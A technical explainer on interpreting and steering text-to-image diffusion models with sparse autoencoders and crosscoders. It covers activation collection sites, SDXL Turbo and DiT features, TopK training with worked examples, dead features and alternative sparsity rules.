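# Comparing and steering image generators with sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

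## What image generators compute and what a sparse dictionary extracts

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. It computes millions of intermediate numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them where the layout was determined or why a dog came out brown. Sparse autoencoders are small auxiliary networks that rewrite those numbers as short sums of reusable patterns, called features. Researchers hope that people will recognise many of these features, such as fur or a red tint. Crosscoders extend the method to several models, layers or stages of generation at once, so that researchers can compare them. Both tools were developed on language models and later applied to image generators, where researchers can also switch a feature on and see its effect in the picture.

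### From prompt to picture

Most current image generators are latent diffusion models, a design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). These models rely on an image autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a picture and restores it. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) uses the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, which turns a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, with three colour values each, into a grid of 32 × 32 positions with four numbers each. This reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096. All the compute-heavy steps then run on the small grid, called the latent image. According to *Generative Models* (2026), nearly all large image and video generators now work in such a latent space.

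Training starts from a clean latent image $z_0$ and spoils it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The index $t$ sets the noise level. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is near 1, the image is almost intact, and when it is near 0, the image is almost all noise. A network called the denoiser, $\epsilon_\theta$, estimates the noise $\epsilon$ from the noisy image $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and the encoded prompt $c$. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$.

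To generate an image, the sampler, the procedure that runs the model, starts with a grid of pure noise. The denoiser estimates the noise in the grid, the sampler removes some of it, and the two repeat this on the slightly cleaner result. Each application of the denoiser is one denoising step, and an image commonly takes between twenty and a few hundred steps. The image autoencoder's decoder then turns the finished latent image into pixels in a single pass. Flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models, also apply a network repeatedly, but that network is trained to predict a different quantity.

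Coarse structure forms in the early denoising steps and detail in the later ones, according to earlier studies cited in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026). The same layer can therefore carry quite different information at the third step and at the forty-fifth.

A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, which the denoiser in Rombach and colleagues' design uses through cross-attention. The denoiser computes a query vector for each image position, and a key and a value for each text vector. Each position then receives an average of the values, weighted by how well its query matches the corresponding keys. A position where a hat is forming can therefore draw mainly on the vector for "hat".

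### Two designs of denoiser

For years the denoiser was a U-Net, which processes the latent image at progressively coarser resolutions down to a bottleneck and then works back up to full resolution. SDXL Turbo, a fast generator often used in this field, has a U-Net with 11 transformer blocks (groups of transformer layers) that take the prompt as input. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) describes these blocks, which are on the way down, at the bottleneck and on the way up.

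Peebles and Xie showed that diffusion models can work without the U shape. Their diffusion transformer (DiT) cuts the latent image into square patches and turns each patch into one vector, called a token. A 32 × 32 grid cut into 2 × 2 patches gives 256 tokens. In their largest model, each token is a vector of 1,152 numbers, and the tokens pass through 28 transformer blocks with the same structure before a last layer converts them into a noise estimate. The original DiT took class labels such as "malamute" as input; later versions take text prompts. Mainstream models up to about 2023, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, used U-Nets, and transformers have since become common, for example in Stable Diffusion 3 (*oboro*, 2025).

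In a U-Net, the size of the image region that one position covers depends on the layer's depth, while a DiT keeps the same grid of positions from the first block to the last. This difference matters when interpreting the models' internals.

### Guidance and distillation

Generators usually exaggerate the effect of the prompt. The standard technique, classifier-free guidance, comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced the condition (here, the prompt) with an empty one at random, so that one network learned to denoise both with and without it. At generation time the denoiser runs both ways at every step, and the sampler combines the two estimates. In the form that Peebles and Xie use:

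$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for the empty prompt and $s$ for the guidance scale. A scale of 1 gives the ordinary estimate, and a larger scale pushes the image further in the direction the prompt was already moving it. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$, where $w = s - 1$, so $s = 7.5$ corresponds to $w = 6.5$. Guidance improves individual images but reduces the variety among them.

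Guidance also complicates interventions because each layer now produces two sets of activations per step. Surkov and colleagues found that adding a feature to both runs makes its effects inhibit each other. The formula suggests why. If the feature shifts the denoiser's output by $\delta$ in either run, adding it to both cancels the shift inside the bracket and moves the guided estimate by only $\delta$. Adding it to the prompted run alone moves the estimate by $s\delta$. Surkov and colleagues add it to the prompted run and subtract it from the other, which moves the estimate by $(2s-1)\delta$, or $14\delta$ at a scale of 7.5. These figures are rough because denoisers are not linear, but the gap between $\delta$ and $14\delta$ is large.

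Distilled models do away with most of the repetition. A distilled model learns to do in one or a few steps what its teacher does in many. SDXL Turbo is a distilled version of SDXL, and the method behind it comes from Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*. Their student network starts from the weights of a trained diffusion model. It receives real images at one of four noise levels, pure noise included, and has to produce a clean image in one go. Two losses correct it:

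- An adversarial loss uses a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the student's images from real ones. The student's loss falls when the discriminator takes its images for real.
- A distillation loss adds fresh noise to the student's image, lets a frozen teacher model denoise it, and penalises the squared distance between the student's image and the teacher's.

The resulting student model generates an image in one to four steps without guidance. With four steps, the larger version outperformed SDXL at 512 × 512 pixels.

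An ablation in the same paper measured image quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The adversarial loss alone gave an FID of 20.8, both losses together gave 20.6, and the distillation loss alone gave 315.6. A different weighting of the distillation loss improved the match with the prompt, and the final models use it. A student that started from random weights collapsed, with an FID of 293.6. Much of what the student shares with existing diffusion models therefore probably comes from its starting weights, and less from imitating the teacher during distillation. Later methods use different training setups. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes one called LADD, which evaluates images using the features of a pretrained latent diffusion network.

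### Activations, neurons and superposition

Every layer of the denoiser computes a grid of vectors, one for each image position. An activation here means one such vector, at one layer, one position and one denoising step. In the SDXL Turbo blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied, the grid has 16 × 16 positions and each vector has 1,280 numbers, so one block produces 327,680 numbers per step. With a single step and no guidance, those are all the numbers that block produces for a picture, which partly explains why SDXL Turbo became a favourite subject.

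The obvious units to inspect are single neurons, each of which contributes one number, but they are often hard to interpret. In the most famous case, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, retells the story of the InceptionV1 neuron.

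Elhage and colleagues offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting those directions overlap a little. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron reacts to all three features, and neither neuron represents just one. If only one feature is present, it can still be identified because its direction matches the activation best, but if all three are present at equal strength, they add up to zero and the information is lost.

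The scheme therefore needs sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once. Real layers have more room than the toy example, since a 1,280-dimensional space holds a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features suit superposition best, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

Researchers now disagree about whether superposition is the right diagnosis. Cammarata argues that it was the wrong one for InceptionV1, where flaws in the architecture overloaded the late layers and weak tools made the problem look worse. According to Cammarata, ordinary architectural improvements make 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and data. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a pointed V-shaped contour that cats and cars share. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks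 Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

Work on language models has moved toward Cammarata's view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026) confirm in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron can fire on unrelated inputs, but it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

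None of this work concerns diffusion models, where comparisons so far favour learned features. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, found sparse autoencoder features more interpretable than neurons in Flux 1, a large DiT. Surkov and colleagues edited images with features and with neurons, and the features did better in eight of nine kinds of edit. The practical case for a dictionary depends on its features outperforming neurons, whether or not the theory of superposition is correct, so every comparison should include neurons.

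### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation $h$, a vector of $d$ numbers, in two moves. In the notation of Surkov and colleagues, an encoder first computes a list $s$ of $n$ feature activations:

$$s = \sigma\big(W^{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}}\big)$$

The matrix $W^{\text{enc}}$ and the two offsets $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a function that leaves most entries of $s$ at zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

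$$h' = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,f_i$$

Each $f_i$, the decoder direction of feature $i$, is a learned vector with the same dimension as $h$. The reconstruction is the sum of each active feature's activation times its decoder direction, and only a few features are active. Training makes $h'$ resemble $h$ while some rule, most often TopK, keeps $s$ sparse. The full set of features is called the dictionary.

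An SAE expands its input, unlike the image autoencoder described above, which compresses a picture into fewer numbers. The SAE for SDXL Turbo turns 1,280 numbers into 5,120 feature activations, at most 160 of which are nonzero in the version that Surkov and colleagues preferred. They apply the same encoder at every image position, so each feature yields a 16 × 16 map of where in the picture it is active. Each feature's decoder direction is in the same space as the activations, so steering works by adding that direction to them during generation, at chosen positions and at a chosen strength.

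A crosscoder is an SAE with one shared set of feature activations and a separate decoder for each model, layer or denoising step, so each feature has a decoder vector for each one. If a feature's vector is long in one model and close to zero in another, researchers take the feature to be specific to the first model.

In 2019 Bau and colleagues interpreted single neurons in generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator, and manipulated them to edit images. They found the right neurons using labelled maps of what each picture region shows. SAEs became popular in 2023 through work on language models. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed the neuron activations of a small model, work the company presented in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, while Cunningham and colleagues decomposed the vectors that pass between layers. In 2024 Daujotas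 steered the image generator Kandinsky by applying an SAE to the image embeddings it takes as input. That same year, Surkov and colleagues trained the first SAEs on the intermediate activations of a text-to-image diffusion model. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in October 2024, again for language models.

### What a feature has to prove

Calling something "the moustache feature" implies that it helps reconstruct the activations, that it corresponds to something people recognise, and that changing it changes the image as expected. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

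The original neurons reconstruct every activation perfectly, so an SAE improves on them only if its shorter sums are also easier to understand. Yeung and colleagues point out that an SAE learns whatever lowers its reconstruction loss, and that reconstruction alone cannot show when a feature acts during generation. To find that out, they had to switch the prompt at a known step and check whether that step could be identified from the features.

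A feature that is active wherever there is a saddle may track saddles, horses, or the brown of leather, and the images that activate it most strongly are not always enough to tell which. Even if it reliably tracks saddles, it may have little influence on whether the generator draws one.

A successful edit also doesn't prove that a feature has one clear meaning. Surkov and colleagues tested a crude baseline that copied whole activations from one generation into another without using a dictionary. They found it highly effective, though mostly less so than their features.

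Some studies evaluate reconstruction, interpretability and steering separately. Shabalin and colleagues report that their SAEs reconstruct activations accurately, and they separately compare the SAEs' interpretability with that of neurons and test steering. They also tried a dictionary of activations taken from the data instead of learned directions, and it was about as interpretable as their SAEs. For crosscoders on language models, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) measures explained variance and scores how well a written explanation predicts where a feature is active. It then tests steering, but only for features whose explanations relate to a difference in how the models behave.

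## Choosing which activations to collect

A sparse autoencoder can only find features in the activations that researchers train it on, so they first have to decide where to collect them. Most work on image generators has used one of four places:

| Source of the activations | One vector for each | What the vector can reflect | What an edit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image embedding that conditions the generator | picture | a reference picture as a whole | the input for the whole picture |
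| Output of the text encoder | piece of the prompt | the prompt | the prompt as the denoiser receives it |
| Update from a U-Net cross-attention block | image position and denoising step | what that block adds | chosen positions at chosen steps |
| Residual stream of a DiT | image position and denoising step | everything the layers so far have added | chosen positions at chosen steps |

The residual stream is a running total. Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received and passes the sum on.

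### Features of the generator's inputs

In an early experiment, *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, 2024) trained an SAE on the output of a CLIP-family image encoder rather than on the denoiser's activations. The encoder condenses a picture into one vector of 1,280 numbers, from which the generator Kandinsky 2.2 can produce a new picture. The SAE was trained on 1.4 million ImageNet images and had 163,840 features, of which about 58,000 were ever active. Its reconstruction explained 88% of the variance but lost some of the pictures' aesthetic quality, so Daujotas computed what the SAE had missed and added it back during every edit.

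To preview a feature, Daujotas applied it very strongly to a standard template picture. A human reviewer judged that 88% of 200 random previews clearly showed the intended change. The features included golden retrievers, times of day and "there being two of something". Because one vector describes the whole picture, an edit can't target one corner of it. The dictionary also describes CLIP more than Kandinsky. Daujotas expected the same features to work in other generators that take CLIP embeddings, so studying them explains little about how any one denoiser works.

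Researchers can also edit the input from the text encoder. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE on the second-to-last layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, treating the vector for each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate sample.

A feature found in the text encoder has no image position, because the encoder finishes before the first denoising step and each of its vectors belongs to a place in the prompt. Cross-attention later passes the vector for "hat" to whichever image positions match it, so editing that vector affects all of them, and a user can't change only one of two hats. The encoder also never receives the noise from which the picture starts, so "A dog on a lawn" gives the same vectors every time. If one picture shows a brown dog and the next a white one, no text-encoder feature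 can distinguish them. Shabalin and colleagues have a similar reservation about Concept Steerers, a method that suppresses unwanted concepts through the text encoder. They consider this site less likely to show the concepts that the denoiser itself uses.

Steering the text vectors still works to a degree. Olson and colleagues pushed them toward a feature and used classifier-free guidance to push the comparison run away from it. To name the features, they kept those active on nouns, adjectives and adverbs in a set of captions, about 10% of the dictionary. They then generated pictures with and without each feature and had a vision-language model list the differences, which gave labels such as "desert", "elderly" and "blonde hair".

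Olson and colleagues used CLIP similarity to check 100 pairs of prompts and labels. Unsteered images scored 0.264 against their own prompts. Steered images scored 0.216 against the original prompts and 0.228 against the prompts with the label added. They take this rise as evidence that the features mean what their labels suggest. However, they don't report how unsteered images score against the longer prompts. If adding the label raises the score for any image, part of the 0.012 rise isn't due to steering. The fall from 0.264 to 0.216 is four times as large, so steering also moved the images away from their original prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, was much harder to steer, and many features in its dictionary had no clear meaning.

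### The blocks of SDXL Turbo

To find features of the picture itself, researchers have to collect activations from inside the denoiser. Surkov and colleagues removed the updates of SDXL Turbo's 11 cross-attention blocks, one block at a time, and looked at the resulting images. They then trained a separate SAE on each of the four blocks whose updates had the largest visible effect when removed: down.2.1 in the downsampling path, mid.0 at the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the upsampling path.

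The block down.2.1 seems to set the composition. Without it, objects change size and orientation, and the framing shifts. For a prompt about a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, the block's most active features included ones for the sloth, the tuxedo and the strings of lights in the background. Turning off one of the light features removed the lights.

Block up.0.0 adds local detail. Its features for the same picture included suit buttons, collars and an animal's lower jaw. Edits there work well in a small area but seem to need suitable context from the other blocks. Colour and style come mostly from up.0.1, whose features controlled shadows, an orange or blue tint and the texture of the sloth's hair. SDXL users already called down.2.1 the composition block and up.0.1 the style block before anyone trained SAEs on them.

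Some measurements support these roles. Surkov and colleagues calculated how far the pixels that activate a feature differ from that feature's average colour, on a scale that goes up to 765. The mean distance was 73.8 for up.0.1 and about 85 or 86 for the other three blocks. That fits a block concerned with colour, though the features within each block vary by more than this gap. They also strengthened features and measured how much the pixels changed. In up.0.1, at the highest strength, the change was 98.9 where the feature was active and 34.7 where it was not. In down.2.1 the figures were 128.9 and 105.6, so a composition feature changes nearly the whole picture. (The caption of the published table has "inside" and "outside" the other way round, but the paper's text and example edits fit this reading.)

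The role of mid.0 is unclear. Many of its features are active in recognisable places, such as the lower right part of faces or the left edge of the main object, but changing them barely alters the image. On their project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues suggest that it assigns "low-level abstract semantics", but this description does little to clarify its role. Lei and Yao (2026), in the later *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary on the same four blocks of SDXL 1.0, the full model. One of the mid.0 features they picked out was active on the bodies of cats, dogs and horses and 10 to 100 times weaker on the other concepts they tested. So mid.0 may carry information about general body shape, at least in the full model.

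The evidence on down.2.1 conflicts. Its features had some of the strongest effects in edits that Surkov and colleagues made by hand. But in RIEBench, their benchmark for copying features from one generation into another, the automatic procedure rarely selected them, a result they call surprising. The procedure mostly selected features from up.0.1 for changes of colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for other edits.

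The selection rule may explain much of it. The benchmark generates two images from the same noise, using prompts that differ in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny", and ranks features by how much their share of the total activation differs between the two. The images often have nearly the same composition, so many composition features would be about equally active in both and rank low, even if they strongly affect the picture. The rule also measures how active a feature is rather than its effect on the picture, which the hand-made edits show.

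Lei and Yao's results also suggest that down.2.1 matters. They compared prompts with and without a concept and followed the relevant features over 50 denoising steps. For most concepts, down.2.1 contributed the largest share of the activation throughout, although its share generally fell while those of mid.0 and up.0.1 grew. This again measures activation, and in a different model. A better test would copy the same number of features from each block and compare the resulting images. Until someone runs that test, the removal experiment is the most direct evidence, and it supports the composition role.

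### Block update or residual stream

Surkov and colleagues trained on updates because they wanted to know what each block is responsible for. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is the vector that enters a block and $u$ is the block's update, then the vector that leaves is

$$h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + u$$

Suppose earlier blocks have established a hat at some position and the current block makes it red. The residual stream $h_{\text{out}}$ contains both the hat and the red, while the update $u$ may contain only the red. A dictionary of updates therefore helps locate where something happens, while a dictionary of the stream shows what the model has represented so far. For steering, the two dictionaries differ only in which features they provide, because adding a feature's direction to $u$ also adds it to $h_{\text{out}}$.

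A DiT doesn't divide naturally into a few blocks as a U-Net does, and researchers have mostly used its residual stream. Shabalin and colleagues trained most of their SAEs at layer 18 of FLUX.1 Schnell, a distilled version of Flux 1, because that layer is halfway through the model's parameters. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained 150 SAEs on two one-step DiTs, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, at five layers. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate SAE for each of the 28 layers of PixArt, another DiT.

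The stream can be hard to train on. In Flux, a few dozen directions hold most of the variance. Shabalin and colleagues found that an SAE trained on the raw stream could explain over 60% of the variance while more than 99% of its features were dead (almost never active). Normalising the activations first brought the share of dead features below 30%. At an early layer of Nitro, Xu and colleagues found that one SAE explained 99.97% of the variance, but only 1.5% of its features were active on a sample of 256,000 vectors. A layer that is very easy to reconstruct may therefore be a poor place to look for a wide range of features.

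Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE at layer 18 of FLUX.1 Schnell, but on the layer's update rather than the stream. They chose that layer because it has large activations and strongly influences the image. Their features work in Flux when added to the output of every layer from the 18th onward. Shabalin and colleagues added theirs at the layer where they trained the SAE, and found that the prompt has to be related to the feature. For example, an anime-style feature changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". The two studies differ in too many other ways, including image resolution and sparsity, to show whether updates or the stream make better training data.

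### How much data, and from which runs

Activations inside the denoiser add up quickly. Each of the four SDXL Turbo blocks has a 16 × 16 map, which gives 256 vectors per image. Surkov and colleagues ran the model for one step on 1.5 million prompts:

$$1{,}500{,}000 \times 16 \times 16 = 384{,}000{,}000 \text{ vectors per block}$$

With 1,280 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, that is about one terabyte for each block.

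These vectors are far from independent, because 256 of them come from each picture and neighbouring positions tend to be alike, so researchers can discard many of them. For Flux, where the map has 64 × 64 positions, Surkov and colleagues kept a random tenth, or 410 vectors per prompt, from a million prompts. To test the effect of sampling on PixArt, Huang and colleagues used the same 80,000 image-text pairs to train one set of plain SAEs on all positions and another on a random sixteenth. On new data, the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.935 with all positions and 0.962 with the sample. The squared error hardly changed. Adding pictures probably helps more than keeping more positions from each picture.

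An SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for something that rarely appears in its training data, so the choice of prompts or images limits what its dictionary can contain. For example, Daujotas's dictionary includes many dog breeds, as does ImageNet. Daujotas planned to add images from LAION, a large web collection, to get more features for style and beauty. Surkov and colleagues took their SDXL Turbo prompts from LAION-COCO, a set of machine-written captions for web images, while Lei and Yao used 10,000 captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. A researcher who wants features for painting styles would do better with captions that often mention them.

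Activations can also be collected from real pictures. Huang and colleagues added noise to captioned pictures and ran the denoiser once at the chosen noise level. This takes less compute than collecting activations at the fortieth step of a real generation, which requires running the previous 39 steps first. The drawback is that half-finished images from the generator may contain mistakes that are absent from noisy photographs, and so from the training data of a dictionary trained on photographs.

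One-step generation also takes little compute, but the denoiser receives only pure noise and a prompt, never a half-finished picture. In *SAeUron* (2025), Cywiński and Deja instead collected activations from cross-attention blocks of Stable Diffusion at every denoising step. Many-step runs also produce far more data per prompt. At the resolution that Lei and Yao used, each block of SDXL has 1,024 positions, so 50 steps give 51,200 vectors per image. Their 10,000 prompts could supply 512 million vectors per block, which is more than Surkov and colleagues obtained from 150 times as many prompts. However, those vectors would come from only 10,000 different pictures. Surkov and colleagues found that their one-step features also work in SDXL's many-step process, so one-step data may be enough for some purposes.

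For models that use classifier-free guidance, researchers must also choose whether to collect activations from the run with the prompt, the run without it, or both. The two runs receive the same noisy image. Early on, that image contains little of what the prompt describes, so the run without the prompt is unlikely to activate features for it. Later, the partly denoised image shows that content, so both runs can activate those features. Training on the prompted run should therefore suit a study of how the prompt takes effect. Including both runs would cover everything the denoiser computes, but with twice as much data to process. Researchers seem to have studied this choice very little, and those who train on SDXL Turbo don't face it, because that model works without guidance.

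## Training a k-sparse autoencoder and checking the dictionary

Researchers usually turn collected activations into a dictionary by training a k-sparse autoencoder, also called a TopK SAE. It reconstructs each activation using only the k features with the largest values. Surkov and colleagues, Shabalin and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all trained SAEs of this kind. They built on the training recipe that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) worked out on language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

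### One training step

Training repeats the same few operations on each activation $h$:

1. Subtract the learned bias $b_{\text{pre}}$, which ideally lies near the average activation.
2. Multiply the result by the encoder matrix, which gives one value per feature.
3. Keep the k largest values and set the others to zero.
4. Multiply each kept value by its feature's decoder direction, add these vectors together and add the bias back.
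5. Compute the squared distance between this reconstruction and $h$.
6. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the distance.

Suppose a toy case has three-dimensional activations, five features and k = 2. If $h = (2, 2, 4)$ and $b_{\text{pre}} = (1, 0, 1)$, subtracting the bias leaves $(1, 2, 3)$. Each feature's encoder weights start equal to its decoder direction, as Gao and colleagues recommend, so a feature's value is the dot product of its direction with $(1, 2, 3)$.

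| Feature | Direction | Value | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −1.2 | 0 |

Features 3 and 4 have the largest values, and the decoder combines them:

$$h' = (1, 0, 1) + 3.0\,(0, 0, 1) + 2.2\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.32,\ 1.76,\ 4)$$

The leftover error is $e = h - h' = (-0.32,\ 0.24,\ 0)$, and its squared length is $0.1024 + 0.0576 = 0.16$.

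Gradient descent then moves each active feature's decoder direction by $2\eta s_i e$, where $s_i$ is the feature's activation and $\eta$ the step size. With $\eta = 0.01$, feature 4's direction moves from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to about (0.586, 0.810, 0), which is closer to the data. Feature 3 and the bias also shift a little. After the decoder directions are rescaled to length 1, the error on this activation is about 0.08, half of what it was. In practice each step averages over many activations. Surkov and colleagues used batches of 4,096, so one pass over their 384 million vectors per block takes 93,750 steps.

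Allowing a third feature would not have helped. Feature 2 has the next largest value, but its direction overlaps with feature 4's, so adding it counts the same content twice and raises the error from 0.16 to 3.2. Training reduces such double counting only for the k used in training. Gao and colleagues changed k after training and found that reconstruction improved slightly above the original k, then became much worse. Anyone who may need several values of k should therefore train for them, either with separate SAEs or with a loss that combines two values, which Gao and colleagues also tested.

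### Dead features

Features 1, 2 and 5 contributed nothing to the reconstruction above, so a tiny change to their weights would not have altered the error. Their gradient was therefore zero, and their weights did not change. This is harmless if other activations use these features. But a feature that is never among the k largest for any activation never receives a gradient and stays dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead when they did nothing to prevent it.

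Starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder helps. Gao and colleagues also add an auxiliary loss, often called AuxK. It takes the dead features with the largest values, usually a few hundred, and scores how well they reconstruct the error that the live features left:

$$L = \|h - h'\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat e\|^2$$

Here $\hat e$ is the sum of those dead features' contributions, and $\alpha$ is small, typically 1/32. The dead features now affect the loss, so they receive a gradient toward whatever the dictionary is missing. In the toy case, that would be the direction (−0.32, 0.24, 0). With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million features in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE were dead. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the technique to dictionaries that cover several layers of a network.

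Surkov and colleagues used the auxiliary loss on SDXL Turbo with 256 dead features at a time and found no dead features after training. (Their published formula compares $\hat e$ with the whole activation $h$ rather than the leftover error, although they say they follow Gao and colleagues.) But Shabalin and colleagues found that nearly all features were dead on Flux's raw residual stream, with or without the auxiliary loss.

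Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why the same recipe works on one model and fails on another. If $\mu$ is the average activation and $w_i$ holds feature $i$'s encoder weights, the feature's value before training is

$$w_i \cdot h = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (h - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second depends on what the activation contains. Suppose one number in the activation is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A feature with a weight of +0.01 on that number gets a constant +10 and is active on every input, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets a constant −10 and is never active.

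Simon and colleagues measure the problem by $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, the size of the average activation relative to the variation around it. Their estimate of the share of features that are dead before training starts is

$$P(\text{dead}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $C$ is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 activations, and $t_k$ depends on the fraction of features that TopK keeps. If $t_k$ is zero, the formula counts only features whose values are always negative. At $\gamma = 15$ that is 39% of them. For an SAE that keeps 64 of 8,192 features, $t_k$ is about 2.42 and the estimate rises to 98%, because the same few features rank highest on nearly every input. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, including vision models, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of features that TopK left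 dead.

The auxiliary loss can't revive a feature whose value is always negative, because it also sets negative values to zero. Only a change in the bias can make that value positive, and when the average activation is large, the bias moves toward it slowly. In simulations with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of features were still dead after two million steps. The remedy is to start the bias at the average activation, or at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. For AlphaFold3, a protein model, starting at the average cut the share of dead features at initialisation from 98% to under 5%.

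Centering is not enough when nearly all the variation lies along a few directions, because only features close to those directions rank among the k largest. The genomic model Evo1 is an extreme case, with 99% of its variance in 4 of 4,096 directions, and 73% of its features were dead at the start even after centering. Whitening, which rotates the activations to their main directions of variation and rescales them so that all vary equally, solved this. Shabalin and colleagues also whitened the activations for Flux, though rescaling each number without the rotation worked about as well. Without any normalisation, fewer than 1,000 features survived. These seemed interpretable, so inspecting only live features would not have revealed that most of the dictionary was dead.

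A count of dead features also depends on how long researchers wait before calling a feature dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that many features counted as dead still activated occasionally, but much less often than its cutoff required. Surkov and colleagues waited for 10 million activations, and Xu and colleagues for 256,000. One of Xu and colleagues' generators has 4,096 positions per image, so 256,000 activations is only about 63 images' worth. A feature for something rare could easily be counted as dead after so few.

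### Other ways to enforce sparsity

TopK sets the number of active features exactly, but it gives a patch of empty sky as many as a face under a patterned hat. Other rules let the number vary, so researchers have to control it another way.

| Rule | Set in advance | Learned or tuned | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | k features for every activation | settings of the auxiliary loss | same k for simple and complex activations |
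| BatchTopK | an average of k per activation | a cutoff for use after training, plus the auxiliary loss | a feature's activation depends on the rest of the batch during training |
| L1 | no number of features | strength of the penalty | makes active features too weak |
| JumpReLU | no number of features | a threshold for each feature, strength of the penalty | the final number can miss the target |

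*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces BatchTopK, which keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ activations, so one activation may use more features than another. After training, a single global threshold replaces the batch rule. Bussmann and colleagues estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest value kept in each batch over several batches. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that with a fixed threshold, an input's features no longer depend on which other inputs share its batch.

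On two small language models, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK with the same average number of active features. Some activations used a single feature and others more than 80. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people find the features equally readable. BatchTopK also doesn't prevent dead features. In *SynthSAEBench*, more features were dead when an average of only 15 were active, even with the auxiliary loss.

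The older L1 rule penalizes the sum of the feature activations by adding $\lambda\sum_i s_i$ to the squared error. Researchers have to find a $\lambda$ that gives the sparsity they want by trial and error. The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be active. For a single feature of length 1 whose best activation is $a$, the minimum of $(a-s)^2 + \lambda s$ is at $s = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, feature 3 in the toy case would drop from 3.0 to 2.8, which makes the reconstruction worse without making it any sparser. Training could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the activations smaller and the decoder directions longer, so researchers usually fix the directions' length at 1.

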